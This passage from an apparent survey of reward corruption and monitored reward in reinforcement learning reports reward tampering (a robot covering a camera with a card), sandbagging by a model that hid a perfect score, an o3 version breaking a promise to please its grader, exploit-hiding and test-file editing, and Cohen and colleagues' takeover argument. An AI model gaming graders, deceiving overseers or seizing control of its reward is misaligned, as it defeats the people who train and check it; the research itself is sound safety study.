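The example has two rooms, A and B. The robot can drive to either one without fail, or it can wait and let the owner's action influence where it goes. Whenever it waits in B, it sees the owner try to keep it there, and half the time it ends up in A anyway. Two candidate environments explain this:

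- The owner prefers B and tries to keep the robot there, but the attempt fails half the time. The robot sees the owner's action correctly.
- The owner prefers A and tries to send the robot there, which works half the time. Room B is corrupt, so the robot misreads the action.

Both environments predict the same observations with the same probabilities, so more waiting in B won't help. Waiting in A won't help either, because the owner's actions there don't affect where the robot goes, so they reveal no preference. If the robot thinks faults are less likely than sound perception, it concludes that the owner prefers B and stays there permanently. If the owner in fact prefers A, the robot's regret is the highest possible.

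The ambiguity arises only if the robot is uncertain about both its own perception and how reliably the owner's actions work. If it knew how reliable those actions were, it could rule out one of the two environments. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that misleading this agent requires a more contrived situation than misleading one that relies on a reward sensor, so it may be less vulnerable in practice.

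### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies the same idea to actions. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one, asks a person to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose a robot can clean, which its owner rates 1, or press a button, which the owner rates −1 but which adds 10 to any rating the robot receives at that step. If the robot always asks about the action it is taking, it receives 9 for pressing and 1 for cleaning, so it learns to press. If it instead presses the button half the time and chooses which action to ask about independently of the one it takes, the extra 10 appears in half the ratings for each action. The ratings then average 4 for pressing and 6 for cleaning. This preserves the true difference of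 2, so the robot learns to clean.

In a simulated 3D world, standard agents learned to tamper with their feedback, while agents using decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did their task well. The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. If the button raised only the ratings for pressing, the averages would be 4 for pressing and 1 for cleaning, and the robot would learn to press. The person must also know the environment well enough to rate an action by its long-term consequences.

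### Sharp jumps between nearby states

An agent can also check a reading against readings for similar states. The method of Mancuso and colleagues does this by looking for sudden spikes. Nobody has to tell the robot about the shower while it is in the kitchen, but the true reward must change gradually between similar states.

Once the method has found the corrupt states, their neighbours limit what their true rewards can be. For example, the corner tile that read 11 must be worth between 6 and 7. The agent learns from the lower figure, so it never overestimates a corrupt state.

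Mancuso and colleagues suggest using these ranges to decide what to ask a person, though they did not test this. If the robot could ask for the true reward of only one state, it would gain little by asking about the corner and much more by asking about a state on its route whose reward could be anything from 0 to 8.

The method fails when neighbouring states are corrupt in the same way. For example, six tiles in a row might all be worth 5, but damp air makes the sensor read 7 on the last three. If rewards can differ by at most 1 between adjacent tiles, 2 between tiles two apart, and so on, the only conflict is between the third tile and the fourth. The method marks one of these two as corrupt, possibly the wrong one, and accepts the readings of 7 on the fifth and sixth tiles as true.

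### Correcting noise of a known kind

If a sensor errs only some of the time, unlike the one in the shower, an agent that knows how often can undo the average effect. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that the probability of each false reading depends only on the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1. The sensor reads 1 in worthless states 20% of the time (the false-positive rate) and 0 in good states 30% of the time (the false-negative rate). The agent then replaces each reading:

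corrected reading = (reading − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

A reading of 1 becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and a reading of 0 becomes −0.2 ÷ 0.5 = −0.4. The average is now right in both kinds of state:

- good state: 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 1
- worthless state: 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0

In a task that continues indefinitely, this particular correction doesn't change which policy is best, because the uncorrected readings average 0.2 plus half the true reward.

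Correction matters more when there are three possible rewards. Suppose they are 0, 1 and 2, and the sensor's only fault is that it shows 0 in 60% of the cases where the reward is 2. A state worth 2 then has an average reading of 0.8 and looks worse than a state worth 1. Wang and colleagues put the error probabilities into a table, the confusion matrix, and invert it to find what each reading should count for. Here a reading of 2 should count as 5, which makes the average for a state worth 2 correct again, since 0.4 × 5 = 2.

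The corrected readings vary more than the true rewards, so the agent needs more of them. With two possible rewards, Wang and colleagues' proven limit on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − the sum of the error rates)². This factor is 4 for error rates of 20% and 30%, and 100 for 40% and 50%. If the rates add to 1, the sensor reads 1 equally often in good and worthless states, so the readings contain no information.

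If each action in each state has a fixed true reward, an agent that doesn't know the error rates can estimate them by taking the most common reading as the true one and counting the exceptions. Wang and colleagues tried this in CartPole, a game in which the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps. At a noise rate of 0.7, a deep-learning version of Q-learning scored 17 on average with the noisy rewards and 189 with rewards corrected using the estimated error rates. But in the shower, where every reading is 1, the robot would conclude that the true reward is 1 and that the sensor is never wrong.

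Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, extend the idea to rewards on a continuous scale. They train a neural network to predict how likely a given step's reading is to fall in each range, and treat the most likely range as the true one. In simulated movement tasks, their method had the best result or came within 5% of it in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. It can tolerate a lot of noise if the errors are scattered. When 70% of readings are wrong but spread evenly across nine other ranges, the correct range gets 30% of the readings and each wrong range gets about 8%. If most of the errors fell into one wrong range, the method would choose that range.

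Some models drop the assumption that errors follow a fixed pattern. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), a false reading can be anything, but it occurs only with a fixed probability at each step. The shower doesn't fit this model either, because its sensor is wrong on every visit.

Similar corrections now help to train language models. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula above to school maths problems, where another model judges whether each answer is right. To estimate that model's error rates, the researchers set aside a fifth of the problems and change numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. These problems serve the same purpose as safe states, because the researchers know which answers are right. One judging model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct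 ones. A small language model trained on its judgements solved 52.5% of problems without the correction and 59.2% with it.

The correction works only if the two error rates add up to less than 1. Otherwise the judge accepts wrong answers at least as often as right ones, and according to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), more training then leaves the model no better or makes it worse.

However, a checker with a low error rate can still be unsafe. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty answer checkers and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6%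 to 0.6%. None of the studies tested the correction formulas against errors that a model can learn to trigger. One tested a correction on wrong answer keys that repeated the model's own mistakes, and the correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

### Sources that err together

The majority vote works even when errors aren't independent, as long as there is a reliable limit on the number of corrupt states. With seven observers and q = 3, the robot will still learn the truth if all three corrupt states show the same false number. But a common cause can push the number of corrupt states past any such limit. If the robot has seven sensors from a batch that reads high in damp air, all seven may be wrong at once, and more sensors from the same batch won't help.

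*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of the nine is correct if at most four are wrong, but all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

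The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Across the tests, established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

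Safe states don't correct the owner's own mistakes. If the owner misjudges the shower, the laboratory ensures only that the robot hears the misjudgement correctly. Everitt and colleagues expect agents to be safest when they combine several kinds of evidence, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. Combining evidence helps to the extent that the sources go wrong for different reasons. An owner who mistakenly believes that showers are good for robots will repeat the error when rating the shower, telling stories about clean robots and steering the robot towards the bathroom.

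## A reward signal that fits two accounts of its source

A robot may not know what its sensor readings represent, even if the sensor never fails. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can't work this out from rewards alone, and that a sufficiently capable agent would therefore try to take control of whatever delivers the rewards.

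### The box and the camera

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn to improve the world.

After a while, the agent has a long record of rewards and two models that explain it:

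- In the outcome model, the reward is the number on the box.
- In the device model, the reward is the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, the camera sees the same number the box shows. Both models then give every past reward the same probability, so the agent's odds between them don't change. But their predictions differ if the agent does something it hasn't tried, such as holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The device model predicts a reward of 1, while the outcome model predicts whatever number the box shows.

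A planner that cares about future reward has a good reason to try the card. Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left and can keep the box at 0.8 by cleaning. Holding up the card for one step costs at most 0.8 if the outcome model is right. If the device model is right, the robot can leave the card in place and earn 1 per step instead of 0.8, a gain of 200. With a probability p on the device model, the test is worthwhile if

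200 × p > 0.8 × (1 − p)

which holds for any p above about 0.4%.

Anyone who knows the wiring can predict the result of the test. The camera sends the number in its view, so the reward is 1, which refutes the outcome model. A reward of 0.8 would have refuted the device model, but the camera can't send 0.8 while the card is there. This is why Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied us.

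The robot now leaves the card where it is. The only threat to its reward is that the card might fall or someone might take it away, and the robot can always reduce that risk a little further with more guards, spare cameras and energy. People need the same resources and may want their camera back. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

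An agent that reasons with a corrupt reward MDP could instead conclude that the card had caused a false camera reading and that the true reward was still the number on the box. This explanation also predicts a reading of 1, so the test doesn't refute it, but no further test will favour it over the device model. The agent's next action therefore depends on its prior.

### What the argument assumes

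Cohen and colleagues spell out six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias in favour of the outcome model.
4. Testing the models costs little according to either of them.
5. If its range of actions is rich enough, the agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
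6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The assumption about hypotheses seems to hold for current language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of models reasoning about their graders, the automated processes that score their work. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

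The assumption about planning fails for many agents. For example, an agent that plans with the average of its candidate environments would never hold up the card just to see what happens, though it might still discover the trick while exploring at random.

In the example, a bias towards the outcome model would have to push the probability of the device model below 0.4%, or below about 4 in a million if a million steps were left instead of 1,000. A designer could impose a prior that strong only by telling the agent in advance which outcome the reward stands for, and people use reward learning because they find that outcome hard to write down.

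The test may also be risky, because someone might notice the card and switch the robot off for good after the first step. If the robot assigns the two models equal probability, an 11% chance of being switched off is enough to make the test not worth running. Supervision therefore helps, as long as the agent can't test in secret. Cohen and colleagues imagine a covert test in which a helper swaps the operator's keyboard for one with faulty keys.

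The assumption about actions is false for a chess program, which can only move pieces, but it is more plausible for agents that write and run code. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

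None of this shows that an agent would win a contest with people over energy or control, but only the argument's catastrophic conclusion depends on that assumption. A robot that tapes a card to the camera has tampered with its reward even if it loses the card the next morning.

Several proposed remedies remove one of the assumptions. A myopic agent looks only a short way ahead. If the robot considers four steps or fewer and gives the models equal odds, it gains nothing by testing. But once it gives the device model more than 80%, it will hold up the card even for a single step's reward. A risk-averse agent might choose the action with the best worst case. Cleaning earns 0.8 in both models, while leaving the card up could earn nothing in the outcome model if the flat becomes filthy, so this robot cleans. It stays safe only while it considers the outcome model plausible, and a card falling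 in front of the lens by accident could lead it to dismiss that model. Cohen and colleagues discuss both remedies, along with imitation learning, quantilising and inverse reinforcement learning, and have concerns about all five.

### Does training make reward the goal?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes the more basic idea that a trained agent has reward as its goal. Cohen and colleagues define their agent as one that chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. In many real systems, the training algorithm instead uses reward after the agent acts, to strengthen the computations that led to the action.

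A robot rewarded for collecting rubbish might learn a simple rule. In Turner's example, quoted by Betley (2026) in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, the agent grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Reward isn't part of this rule, so a robot that runs on such rules could understand the card trick perfectly and have no motivation to use it. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare such tampering to drugs that increase pleasure directly. Many people know about those drugs and never take them.

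The arithmetic of training supports Turner. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate formula for GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones:

gain in a behaviour's log-weight per batch = learning constant × share of attempts that show the behaviour × its average advantage

The advantage is how much higher those attempts score than the others. If no attempt uses the card, the share and the gain are both zero, however much reward the card would bring. If one attempt in a thousand uses the card and scores far above the rest, training starts to make its use more common.

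Turner's reply shows that reward need not become an agent's goal, though it sometimes may. The reply doesn't rebut the original argument for agents that plan by predicting their rewards.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how far a trained agent can be from the policy that would earn the most reward. In one of its two simple games, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for which it gets a reward of up to 1. It also has three simulated needs and gets extra reward whenever they fall. The extra reward can't exceed 0.75 in an episode, because that is how much need the agent starts with. Pressing a button resets all the needs to zero and immediately gives the agent the reward for that drop.

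Pressing the button once or twice and then finishing the game earns at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked, while an agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75. An agent that perfectly maximised this reward would therefore tamper a little and still finish the game. But with the button available, the trained agents learned to solve the key-and-door game in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and they kept choosing actions almost at random. This fits Turner's view that the best policy for a reward doesn't tell us what training will produce. It isn't reassuring, though, because these agents failed at the task and didn't collect the available reward either. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they did so in only 3 of 20.

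### Grader or user?

Even when evidence can distinguish an outcome from the device that reports it, that doesn't determine which of them a trained system pursues. A language model may have learned exactly what its user wants and still act to get a high score from the grader. Its behaviour won't reveal this as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs cause a model's behaviour. They studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities but not safety.

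The researchers made two copies of one version of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers avoided putting the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

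The researchers gave users and the grader opposite preferences to avoid mistaking a well-meaning model for a reward-seeking one. If the documents had mentioned only the grader's preferences, a well-meaning model might have inferred that users shared them and changed its style for that reason. The researchers saw models make this kind of inference in early trials.

The preferences concerned matters with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader and users, the study included OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European laws. Three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions gave 36 trained copies for each of the four versions. The researchers measured the difference between paired copies in log-odds:

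gap = log-odds of a style when the grader prefers it − log-odds when the grader prefers its opposite

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A change from 95% to 99% is large in log-odds, although it is only four percentage points.

The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the early and late versions against all three other parties. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader stayed flat or changed much less. This counts against the suspicion that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. The growth in the grader's lead was clear on short Python tasks but weaker or uncertain on some longer ones.

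The researchers then tested honesty instead of harmless style choices. In this test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and it can finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others stated the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

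| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version's 87% is close to how often it broke its promise before it saw any documents, so the gap comes from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep its word, and not from the belief that the grader rewarded finishing. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The differences between the columns are therefore better evidence than any single figure. The gap also widened in a second test, in which models could falsify reports.

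In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, so it was not confused about what its developers wanted. It then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on passing tests, and made the promise intending to break it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to the copy having learned its role weakly. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of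 gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For the second model, Kimi K2.5, the difference was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

All the o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. Still, the rise appears in harmless style choices and in two tests of honesty, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one test.

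### Why variety might favour seeking reward

Explaining the rise in o3 requires knowing when training produces reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

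A simple count shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts. A trick that works in only one environment appears in 20% of the attempts there, and reasoning about the grader appears in 2% of attempts everywhere. Both increase the reward equally. If all 1,000 attempts take place in one environment, training reinforces the trick 200 times and the reasoning 20 times. If the model instead makes ten attempts in each of 100 environments, each with its own trick, training reinforces each trick twice but the reasoning still 20 times. This assumes that reinforcing the reasoning in one environment makes it more likely in all the others by the same amount.

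*Physics of RL* gives a fuller model in which skills also improve with practice. With one environment, reward-seeking wins if it already earns more reward than the direct approach or if the model gets better at it faster. Adding environments can make reward-seeking win even when it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more environments this takes. For this to happen, reward-seeking must give an advantage on average and carry over between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task, which the post calls unrealistic.

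Readers of the post also objected that varied training would favour useful general skills such as arithmetic along with reward-seeking, since both carry over from one environment to another. And if a reward-seeker needs the direct skill in each environment anyway, they argued, training might just improve that skill. The o3 study doesn't settle the matter, because it compared earlier and later stages of one run, not more and less varied training.

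An agent that learns a reward by watching an expert can learn more from seeing the expert in several environments, because fewer reward functions fit all the behaviour. But for a model in training, a new environment helps to distinguish what the user wants from what the grader rewards only if the two conflict there. If the grader is wrong there, the model gets reward for following the grader, just as the robot gets reward from the camera when it holds up the card.

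## Rewards that exist but are not shown

So far, the robot has nearly always had a reading to interpret, but in a real flat it would often have none, because the owner is at work or the sensor covers only some rooms. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model an agent that always earns rewards but only sometimes sees them.

In their model, the environment is an ordinary MDP that produces a true reward at every step. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the robot sees that reward. The monitor has its own states (the owner is in or out), actions (ask for a rating, switch on a sensor), dynamics and rewards, which are usually costs. The robot's actions in the flat can also affect the monitor, for example when it drives to the room where the owner is sitting. At each step the robot observes the state of both processes, any monitoring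 cost, and either the true reward or a blank. Its goal is to maximise the discounted true reward, including rewards it never sees, minus the monitoring costs.

### A blank is not a zero

When a supervisor who has been rating a robot's work leaves the room, the ratings stop. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same ratings if present. Spilling water on the floor is as bad as it was before, even if the water dries before the supervisor returns and the robot never receives a bad rating.

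An agent that treats an unseen reward as zero can learn to avoid observing its losses. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C, where the agent can ask to see the reward for any move without a penalty. Between A and B, the agent loses 10 in one direction and earns 2 in the other. Between B and C, it earns 1 in one direction and loses 1 in the other. The best plan is to move between B and C, for a total of zero. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero can instead move between A and B, asking to see the reward only when it earns 2. It counts a gain of 2 on each round trip, when it actually loses 8.

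Parisi and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a grid of nine cells, where the reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering certain bad cells and −0.2 for each monitored step. An agent that counted hidden rewards as zero walked over the bad cells with monitoring off. A second agent learned nothing from steps where the reward was hidden, and it never stopped using monitoring despite the penalty. When this second agent could switch monitoring on only by pressing a button, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

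The method that worked in every version of the grid was a reward model. The agent keeps a table of the average reward it has seen for each action in each environment state, and uses that average whenever the monitor shows a blank. The table ignores the monitor's state, so a spill that earned −1 in front of the owner still counts as −1 when the owner is out.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions:

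- The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.
- For every action in every environment state, there is some situation in which the monitor shows the reward.
- The monitor shows either the true reward or a blank, which rules out the sensor in the shower.

With enough exploration, the agent then sees every reward infinitely often, so its averages approach the true values and the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies. Hidden rewards still slow learning, and when the rewards were noisy, an agent that saw the reward every time learned up to twice as fast.

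### When a reading is worth its price

Whether the robot should give up reward for a reading depends on how many steps it has left to use what it learns. Suppose it earns a known 0.5 per step in the kitchen, while in the study it earns either 1 per step, with probability 0.4, or nothing. It has n steps left, and travel time is negligible. Without a sensor, the study is worth 0.4 per step on average, so the robot stays in the kitchen and earns 0.5n.

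Alternatively, it can spend one step in the study with the sensor on, at a cost of c, and then go to whichever room is better. It expects 0.4 − c from that step. Each later step brings 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages 0.7. The reading is worth buying if

0.4 − c + 0.7 × (n − 1) > 0.5n

which simplifies to c < 0.2n − 0.3. With 100 steps left, the robot should pay anything up to 19.7. At a price of 0.2, three remaining steps are enough. Visiting the study with the sensor off would be pointless, since it costs 0.1 on average and teaches the robot nothing.

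Once the robot has its reading, it should switch the sensor off. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a similar case, in which the best policy is to leave monitoring off, walk to the goal, and collect a reward the agent doesn't observe.

The idea of paying to see rewards predates the monitored MDP. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, studies agents that see a reward only if they pay a fixed price for it. In a bandit problem, the best strategy is to pay to see rewards for a while and then stop for good. An agent that declines to pay learns nothing new and has less time left to use what it might learn, so seeing a reward can't be more valuable at the next step.

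Deciding when to stop taking readings is harder, because a single reading of a noisy reward often has no value by itself. In a variation on the example, the study gives a reward of 1 on either 70% or 30% of steps and 0 on the rest, and the robot assigns the 70% case a probability of 0.25. One reading of 1 raises that probability to about 0.44, which makes the study worth 0.475 per step, still less than the kitchen's 0.5. A robot that considers only the next reading therefore never takes one. But two readings of 1 raise the probability to 0.64 and the study's value to 0.558. This happens 19% of the time, so with 1,000 steps left, a plan to take two readings gains about 11 on average, before subtracting the reward given up to take them.

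Krueger and colleagues' algorithm estimates how many observations of the reward it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent keeps observing while the total penalty for those observations is below a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing to its current choice. In their tests, the algorithm was never quite the best method, but it coped better than the others when the penalty changed.

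Worst-case regret is also higher when an agent must give up some reward for each reading. When two actions are almost equally good, an ordinary agent loses little while it finds out which is better, but this agent loses the full amount for every reading. Over n steps, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

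An agent gains nothing from observing a reward that can't affect its decisions. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing what that position is worth can't improve any decision. A robot that must cross a long hall before choosing between two rooms should check only the rewards in the rooms. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, consider the opposite case, where the paths divide at the start. Every reward along the way then affects which path is better, so the agent should check them all. They relate the problem to the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

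In this earlier work, the agent can always observe the reward by accepting a penalty. A monitor may not provide the reward on request, because the owner may be out or the robot may first have to fetch a device and charge it.

### Rewards that never appear

The convergence proof requires every reward to be visible at some time, which is not the case in many flats. If no sensor covers the balcony and the owner never goes there, the robot will get a blank on every visit. As with the mirror environments earlier, no amount of data will distinguish an environment where the balcony is worth 1 from one where it is worth −1.

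This matters only if the environments require different behaviour. Parisi and colleagues call a monitored MDP solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every environment that the agent can't tell apart from the real one. If the robot crosses a doormat once every morning, whatever it does later, hiding the doormat's reward does no harm. Hiding the balcony's reward can do harm, because the robot has to decide whether to go there. If the monitor never shows any reward at all, the robot can learn nothing about what it should do.

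For the unsolvable cases, Parisi and colleagues propose that the agent give each reward it can never see the lowest value that reward could have, and then follow the best policy for that environment. This gives the agent a definite goal even though the true optimum is unknowable. Because the hidden rewards are at least as high as the agent assumed, its policy is guaranteed to earn at least as much as the agent expected.

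Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the drawback of this caution with an agent that can move up to reach some gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The cautious agent takes the gold, even when the treasure is there.

The rule maximises the worst-case reward rather than minimising the worst-case regret. If the kitchen is worth 0 per step and the balcony anything from −0.1 to 1, the cautious robot stays in the kitchen and may miss out on 1 per step. On the balcony, it would lose at most 0.1 per step. The rule also depends heavily on the lower limit, which the designer has to supply. If that limit is −10, a robot will not cross one unmonitored tile to reach a goal worth 1, even if the tile is harmless.

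### Looking first, then assuming the worst

A learning agent faces a further difficulty because it starts without having seen any rewards. It won't explore if it assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen, but if it is optimistic, it will keep returning to the balcony forever in the hope of a reading.

The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues, Monitored MBIE-EB, deals with this by alternating between two kinds of episode. In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores the task and looks for rewards it has never seen. It favours actions for which a reading still seems possible. If N attempts at an action have produced only blanks, the highest plausible chance of a reading is

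1 − e^(−b/N)

where b is a constant that sets how sure the agent wants to be. With b = 3, this is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest in the balcony.

In an "optimise" episode, the agent pursues the task. For each reward it has seen at least once, it uses the average observed value, and for every other reward it assumes the lowest possible value. It also adds a bonus for things it has tried only a few times, which shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of tries. The number of "observe" episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With a base-2 logarithm, about 10 of the first 1,000 episodes and 20 of the first million are "observe" episodes.

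Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best cautious policy on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

|S| × |A| × H ÷ (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of combined states and actions of the environment and the monitor, and H is the length of the longest episode. The new quantity, ρ, is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. The limit is 20 times larger with a sensor that works 5% of the time than with one that always works. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ.

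The limit is far too large to use as a forecast. With γ = 0.99, discounting alone contributes a factor of 10 billion. The proof also puts all the observe episodes first, whereas the experiments spread them out and used settings tuned by hand for each environment.

In the main experiment, the agent had to reach a treasure chest worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards never appeared. A button switched on monitoring, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. The new algorithm found the best cautious policy even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time, though it then needed much longer. When the researchers supplied the monitor's rules in advance, the algorithm needed about 30% fewer steps. The best earlier algorithm, from *Beyond Optimism*, started with random guesses about the hidden cells and kept walking into them, because it never saw rewards that could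 correct those guesses. Starting it with pessimistic guesses would eventually have solved this. The new algorithm did better in 43 of 48 test environments and about equally well in the other five.

In the main experiment, the hidden cells were actually worth −10, the value the algorithm assumes. The result shows that an agent can learn to be cautious, but not how much reward it would lose by being cautious when the hidden cells are harmless.

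### Guessing the unseen from the seen

People judge an unwatched room by what they know of similar rooms, rather than assuming the worst. They expect a plant in the study to need water for the same reason as a plant in the kitchen. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) gave an agent this ability by replacing the table of average rewards with a neural network, which can predict rewards in situations the agent has never encountered.

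The simulated robot tends eight plants on a grid of 100 tiles. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room, and the network learned only from rewards there. The robot still watered the plants correctly in both halves. This problem is unsolvable by the definition above, because nothing the robot observes rules out a world where plants on the right should stay dry. A robot that assumed the worst would have stayed out of the right half.

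The robot succeeded because the network responds to a plant's appearance and hardly at all to its location. This assumes that the reward also depends on appearance rather than location, which happened to be true in this test. In the next test, Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering a cactus reduced the reward by 1. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot had never seen a plant it shouldn't water when dry, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants.

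In the journal version, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) measured the failure by dividing the network's average squared error on hidden rewards by its average squared error on visible ones. The ratio was 1.004 in the room without cacti and more than two billion in the room with them. The second ratio is so large mainly because the error on visible rewards was tiny, since mistaking −1 for 1 gives a squared error of only 4. The robot couldn't have calculated the ratio itself, because the calculation requires the hidden rewards.

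The robot can measure its own uncertainty by comparing networks trained on the same visible rewards, which may agree about familiar plants but disagree about strange ones. For a final test, the researchers trained 500 such networks from different random starting points. This time the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had unfamiliar kinds of plants. A cautious robot repeatedly drew ten of the networks and improved its policy for the one that predicted the lowest reward, or for the five that predicted the lowest rewards.

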